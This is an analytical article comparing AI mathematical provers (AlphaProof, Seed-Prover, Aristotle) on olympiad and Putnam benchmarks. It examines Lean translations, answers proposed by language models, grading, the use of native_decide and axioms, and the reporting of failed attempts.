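The PutnamBench results suggest the opposite, but the problem sets differ here too. ByteDance tested Seed-Prover on the full collection, while DeepMind tested AlphaProof only on problems from even-numbered years since 1990 because it had used others for training.

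The results also depend heavily on how much computing power the systems use. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of its Putnam problems with an average of two minutes on one chip, 39.4% with 12 TPU-hours, 45.5% with 50 TPU-days and 56.1% with 500 TPU-days. Seed-Prover solved 30.6% in its light setting, which takes an hour or two per problem, and 50.4% after trying the medium setting on the rest. ByteDance did not use the heavy setting on PutnamBench, so Seed-Prover might have been able to solve more than 50.4%. For past IMO problems, ByteDance used the heavy setting only on those from about 2017 onwards that the medium setting had failed to solve.

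Seed-Prover and AlphaProof both reached 99.6% on the miniF2F test problems, so that benchmark doesn't distinguish them. The *Aristotle* report gives no score on PutnamBench or on past IMO problems outside geometry, so Aristotle can't be included in this comparison.

ByteDance compared its geometry engine, Seed-Geometry, with AlphaGeometry 2. On IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, counted as 50, Seed-Geometry solved 43 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42. On 39 harder problems from IMO shortlists, which list the candidates for each year's paper, Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19. AlphaGeometry 2 had no published result for ten of the 39. Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those ten, so it had no lead on the 29 problems with results for both engines.

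### Results since the 2025 contest

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved the same five problems in 16.5 hours, compared with about a week for the original system, but that is still more than the nine hours students have. The problems were five months old when ByteDance reported the result in December 2025, so it is clearer evidence of increased speed than of an ability to solve new problems.

Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that Aristotle, too, now looks quite different from the system Harmonic used for the IMO, so a test of the public version would not measure the system that solved the 2025 problems. Harmonic has opened Aristotle to outside users, who have applied it to open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some use Aristotle alone, while others have a general language model write a proof and then use Aristotle to translate it into Lean. Success with the second method may show more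 about Aristotle's skill at formalization than about its ability to find a proof.

A list of solved problems also gives no success rate. In the discussion that Meiburg started, Myers asked Harmonic to commit to reporting its failed attempts whenever it announced a solution to an open problem. He argued that mathematicians need to know about the failures to compare an AI system with their own experience. Achim replied to the group but did not address the request.

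AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced that their AI systems scored 100% at the 2026 IMO. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). A perfect score does not require Lean, since graders can also give full marks to proofs in ordinary language.

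## What people supplied and what was checked

All three provers worked from Lean translations of the contest problems, which people wrote by hand. Each company used its own translation. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, a language model proposed the answer. The three companies had their finished proofs scored in different ways.

### Three separate translations

Hubert and colleagues liken DeepMind's hand translation of the problems into Lean to giving students the problems in their own languages. DeepMind had also consulted its two judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. On the first day, Lean experts failed to state Problem 5 of 2024. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator succeeded on Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to prove. AlphaProof could therefore probably have solved them without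 human translators, although someone would still have had to check the formal statements.

Two correct translations of the same problem can differ in how hard they are to prove. Joseph Myers's version of Problem 1 of 2025 uses lines in Euclidean space, and he expected proving it to require new Mathlib tools for handling such lines with coordinates. Stating the problem in terms of whole numbers might avoid that work. Translations can also differ in small details. Harmonic's version of Problem 4 takes the three largest divisors from a sorted list by position, using a command that returns a default value if the position is empty, while Myers's version takes the first three entries and adds them up.

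On 16 July, the second day of the contest, Myers (2025) offered everyone his Lean translations in *IMO 2025 problem statements*. He argued that companies reporting Lean results should all use the same version, either his or another they had publicly agreed on, and that those who did not would deserve criticism for "evading comparability". His files were written for Lean 4.21 and later, and the *Seed-Prover* report gives Lean 4.14 as its default, so ByteDance might have had to adapt them.

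Before the contest, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard raised a related worry in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion started by Jiang (2025). A company that writes its own formal problem statements could privately try several versions until its prover made progress on one. There is no evidence that any of the three companies did this, but a shared translation would have ruled it out. Buzzard asked the organizers for an official Lean translation and received no reply.

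Myers asked Harmonic why it had written its own Lean statements. Its chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied in the discussion Meiburg started that there were no official statements because there had been no official AI competition. He said the IMO would be the right body to organize them the following year. Myers answered that the IMO had apparently been ready to supply them. Its Chief Coordinator had asked him about Lean versions at the start of the event, a few days before the organizers concluded that the companies wanted the problems only in English.

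A bad translation can also make a problem impossible to solve. In December 2025 Myers suggested in the Zulip Chat Archive that when every AI system fails on a PutnamBench problem, the Lean statement may be wrong. Harmonic's first release left out its statement of Problem 6, the one Aristotle failed to solve. Achim posted the statement after Myers asked, so others could check that Aristotle had attempted the right problem.

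### Where the answers came from

Lean users say that a prover works in "easy mode" if the statement already contains the answer and in "hard mode" if the answer is blank. For Problem 3 of 2025, let `Works c` mean that f(n) ≤ cn for every function f in the problem and every n. The two modes then look like this:

```lean
-- hard mode
def answer : ℝ := sorry
theorem problem3 : IsLeast {c | Works c} answer := by sorry

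-- easy mode
theorem problem3 : IsLeast {c | Works c} 4 := by sorry
```

As soon as DeepMind announced its 2024 result, users asked whether the formal statements given to AlphaProof included the answers. Eric Wieser, an AlphaProof developer, confirmed in a discussion he started, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), that the statements left the answer blank. Buzzard said he would otherwise have harshly criticized the claim.

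Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidates for each answer that had to be filled in, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof refuted 98% of the wrong candidates for Problem 2 and slightly more for Problem 1, but far fewer for Problem 6. If almost all of the 500 were wrong, about 5 wrong candidates remained for Problem 1, 10 for Problem 2 and 465 for Problem 6.

ByteDance used a general reasoning model, Seed1.6-Thinking, to propose answers before people translated the problems. Harmonic's published files for Aristotle already contained the answers, so Myers asked whether the prover had worked in easy mode. Achim replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and that the prover received only the final answers, without the reasoning behind them. He declined to explain how that system worked, but the *Aristotle* report later described it as a language model with basic mathematical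 programming tools.

A correct answer can be a large hint. In Problem 4, the possible first terms are the numbers 6 · 12^k · m, where k is zero or more and m is divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The formula implies that every valid first term is a multiple of 6, which is the key to the usual proof. If a prover was given the answer, a score for the prover alone would therefore be too generous. But the companies claimed results for whole systems, and an answer found by one part of a system is not outside help. A model could plausibly have found the answers without human help, since by 17 July, according to Andy Jiang, public language models were sometimes getting the right answer to every problem except the sixth.

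The objection would still apply if people had chosen among the candidate answers. Emily Riehl asked Harmonic whether its separate system had written the complete statements or only proposed answers for people to insert, and the discussion contains no reply. Neither Harmonic nor ByteDance has reported how many candidates its model proposed or how it discarded the wrong ones. DeepMind gives a much more complete account and states in its notes on the 2024 solutions that the system itself wrote the answers in Lean.

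### Who awarded the points

Before the 2024 contest, DeepMind arranged for two independent judges, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, to score its solutions under the IMO's rules. It also stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems were released. The judges gave full marks to all four solutions, including the one from AlphaGeometry 2.

The total of 28 was one point short of gold. In the discussion that Jiang started, Ralph Furman argued that a student with the same four solutions would surely have earned a point on one of the other two problems. Myers disagreed, because the obvious ideas on a hard problem often earn no points. DeepMind's pipeline had generated the right answer to Problem 5, but it was one of 500 guesses and came without a proof.

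ByteDance's 30 points included two points of partial credit for its unfinished Problem 1. Without them, its total would have been 28, still just enough for silver in 2025.

ByteDance Seed described the score as "IMO-certified" and said it had confirmed the figure with the IMO committee. In a version of the announcement shared with Lean users, ByteDance Seed (2025) wrote that the IMO had "officially certified" it. One of the contest's coordinators was sceptical of such language. The coordinator said that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Students' marks are decided more slowly, and coordinators consult one another to keep them consistent. The coordinator knew of no formal rules for AI participation and no explanation of what official certification involved.

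The account does not name ByteDance, so ByteDance's solutions may have received more careful marking. This makes little difference for Problems 3, 4 and 5, which account for most of its score, because they have public Lean proofs that would earn full marks from any grader as long as the formal statements match the problems. The marks for the geometry proof and the two points for Problem 1 depend much more on who did the marking and how.

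Harmonic published its proofs but had no grader, so its score of 35 assumes full marks for each proof. Seed-Prover's five proofs would also score 35 on that assumption, which may be why Harmonic's report lists Seed-Prover with gold rather than silver.

Harmonic's published proof files had some problems that made them harder to check. Bhavik Mehta, a co-author of the AlphaProof paper, found that the theorem statements in the solution files did not match those in the separate statement files. He also found that the project's standard build command did not compile any of the solutions, so running it without errors did not verify them. Another user, Martin Dvořák, built the files successfully on his own computer.

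### Failures and missing results

Andy Jiang objected to Myers's request that Harmonic report its failed attempts on open problems, saying that nobody asks a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they could not answer. Myers replied that leaving out failures creates publication bias, and that choosing between using a lot of computing on a few problems and a little on many is part of the experiment. David Michael Roberts added that customers would want to know if a solution had taken 100 attempts on a huge cluster.

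Before the 2025 contest, Buzzard pointed out that even at the IMO, a company with a poor result could choose not to publish it. The coordinator made a similar complaint afterwards, noting that the IMO publishes students' marks even when they are zero.

### native_decide and the words "formally verified"

Lean can prove some statements by calculation. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel carries out the calculation itself. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result through an extra axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. This is faster and works on some definitions that the kernel cannot evaluate, but an error in the compiler could make Lean accept a false statement.

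Dvořák noticed the extra axiom in Aristotle's proof of Problem 3 and in both of its proofs of Problem 4. Meiburg counted the uses:

| Proof | Uses of `native_decide` | What they calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | How many times 2 divides 8 |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | The size of the set {1, 2, 3}, and three facts that involve sorting |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Ten counts of how often a prime divides a number, and one factorization |

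The calculation in Problem 3 looks like this:

```lean
example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by native_decide
```

The `padicValNat` fact is true because 8 = 2³. The kernel cannot calculate it directly, because Mathlib defines `padicValNat` with a kind of recursion the kernel cannot unfold. The fact about {1, 2, 3} did not need `native_decide`, since plain `decide` proves it.

The Lean developer Kim Morrison reviewed the uses and judged them correct, but found it "scary" that two of the calculations produce runtime errors when Lean evaluates them and then continue with default values. Myers and Mehta traced the errors to the way Harmonic's statement of Problem 4 picks entries out of a list.

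Myers objected that a person had to read the proofs to find out whether they were correct, though he did not argue that they were wrong. He considers a proof formally verified only if it depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and he considers any other proof an informal solution, however convincing. He accepts `native_decide` as a temporary aid, like `sorry`, but not in a finished proof. Niels Voss was more lenient. He would treat the extra axiom as no better than `sorryAx` when there is reason to distrust a proof's author, but would still accept Aristotle's proofs if a trivial edit removed the axiom.

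Achim defended the tactic as very powerful. He said Harmonic rarely found errors in it and reported those it did find. He added that Harmonic could turn it off with little loss of performance but saw no need to when training a system to reason.

Morrison's review and the simplicity of the calculations make a mathematical error very unlikely. Myers's distinction still matters for a comparison with AlphaProof, because DeepMind's final check would have rejected the proofs of Problems 3 and 4. Dvořák did not report the axiom in Problems 1 and 5, so those two appear to meet the stricter standard. The discussion ended in August 2025 without mention of revised files, and it remains unclear whether Harmonic ever replaced the originals.

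AlphaProof needed a strict final check because DeepMind had added a private axiom to its Lean environment to let the search switch from proving a statement to disproving it. In a finished proof, that axiom could be used to prove anything, including false statements. The final check allows only the three standard axioms, which concern logically equivalent propositions, choice and quotients, so it would reject any proof that still relied on the private one.

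ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* report does not state which axioms the four olympiad proofs use. It describes a tool for checking finished proofs, and its sample code ends with the command that lists a theorem's axioms. The Lean files are public, so anyone can run the command on them.

Such checks work best with the original version of the software. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, started by Wieser (2025), Timothy Chow said he got an error when he tried to run one of AlphaProof's published Putnam proofs. Meiburg explained that a tactic used in the proof had since changed substantially, and Wieser told Chow where to find the version DeepMind had used.

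### Geometry proofs

Lean's guarantee does not cover the geometry engines' proofs, which depend on each engine's own rules and can also depend on a drawing. Harmonic's engine, for example, begins by finding the rules that hold numerically in one diagram. A proof can also rely on a drawing to determine which side of a line a point is on, and it may then fail when the same points are arranged differently.

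Myers therefore classes such proofs as informal, including the AlphaGeometry 2 solution that he and Gowers marked in 2024. An informal proof can still be correct and earn full marks, as students' proofs do, and a mathematician can check it by reading it. Google DeepMind explained that the main idea of the AlphaGeometry 2 solution was to add a point E that forms a right angle with two vertices of the triangle, which creates the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needs.

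Harmonic may be a partial exception. Its report describes the geometry solver as working outside Lean, but the reference list describes the public files as containing Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5, which would include the geometry problem. If a person or program converted the solver's proof into a complete Lean proof, the kernel could check it, but the report's account of the solver does not explain how this would have been done.

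### Long proofs and strange ones

ByteDance's proof of Problem 1 is 4,000 lines long. Its proof of Problem 4 is about the same length, and its proof of Problem 3 is half as long. Aristotle's proof of Problem 5 is 98,000 characters long, slightly longer than its proof of Problem 1. Some of this length comes from repetition. Justin Asher found a line in one of Harmonic's files that contains nearly the same argument six times.

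People also seem to need long proofs for combinatorics. Myers wrote the two longest human solutions in Mathlib's olympiad archive, for Problems 3 and 5 of 2024, which are the two problems AlphaProof failed to solve.

AlphaProof's proofs are shorter but often odd. Its solution to Problem 2 of 2024 begins with induction on the number 12, which it writes as `(10)+2`. The substantive argument is all in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Floris van Doorn, who pointed this out, thought a student would probably still get full marks, because IMO graders forgive pointless steps if the right argument is there. Morrison took the strange syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from practising against Lean than from human proofs.

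Lean experts at DeepMind added comments to AlphaProof's 2024 proofs to explain the steps, whereas Aristotle's model wrote its own comments. When DeepMind printed the AlphaProof proofs in *Nature*, it removed the comments so that each proof would fit on a page.
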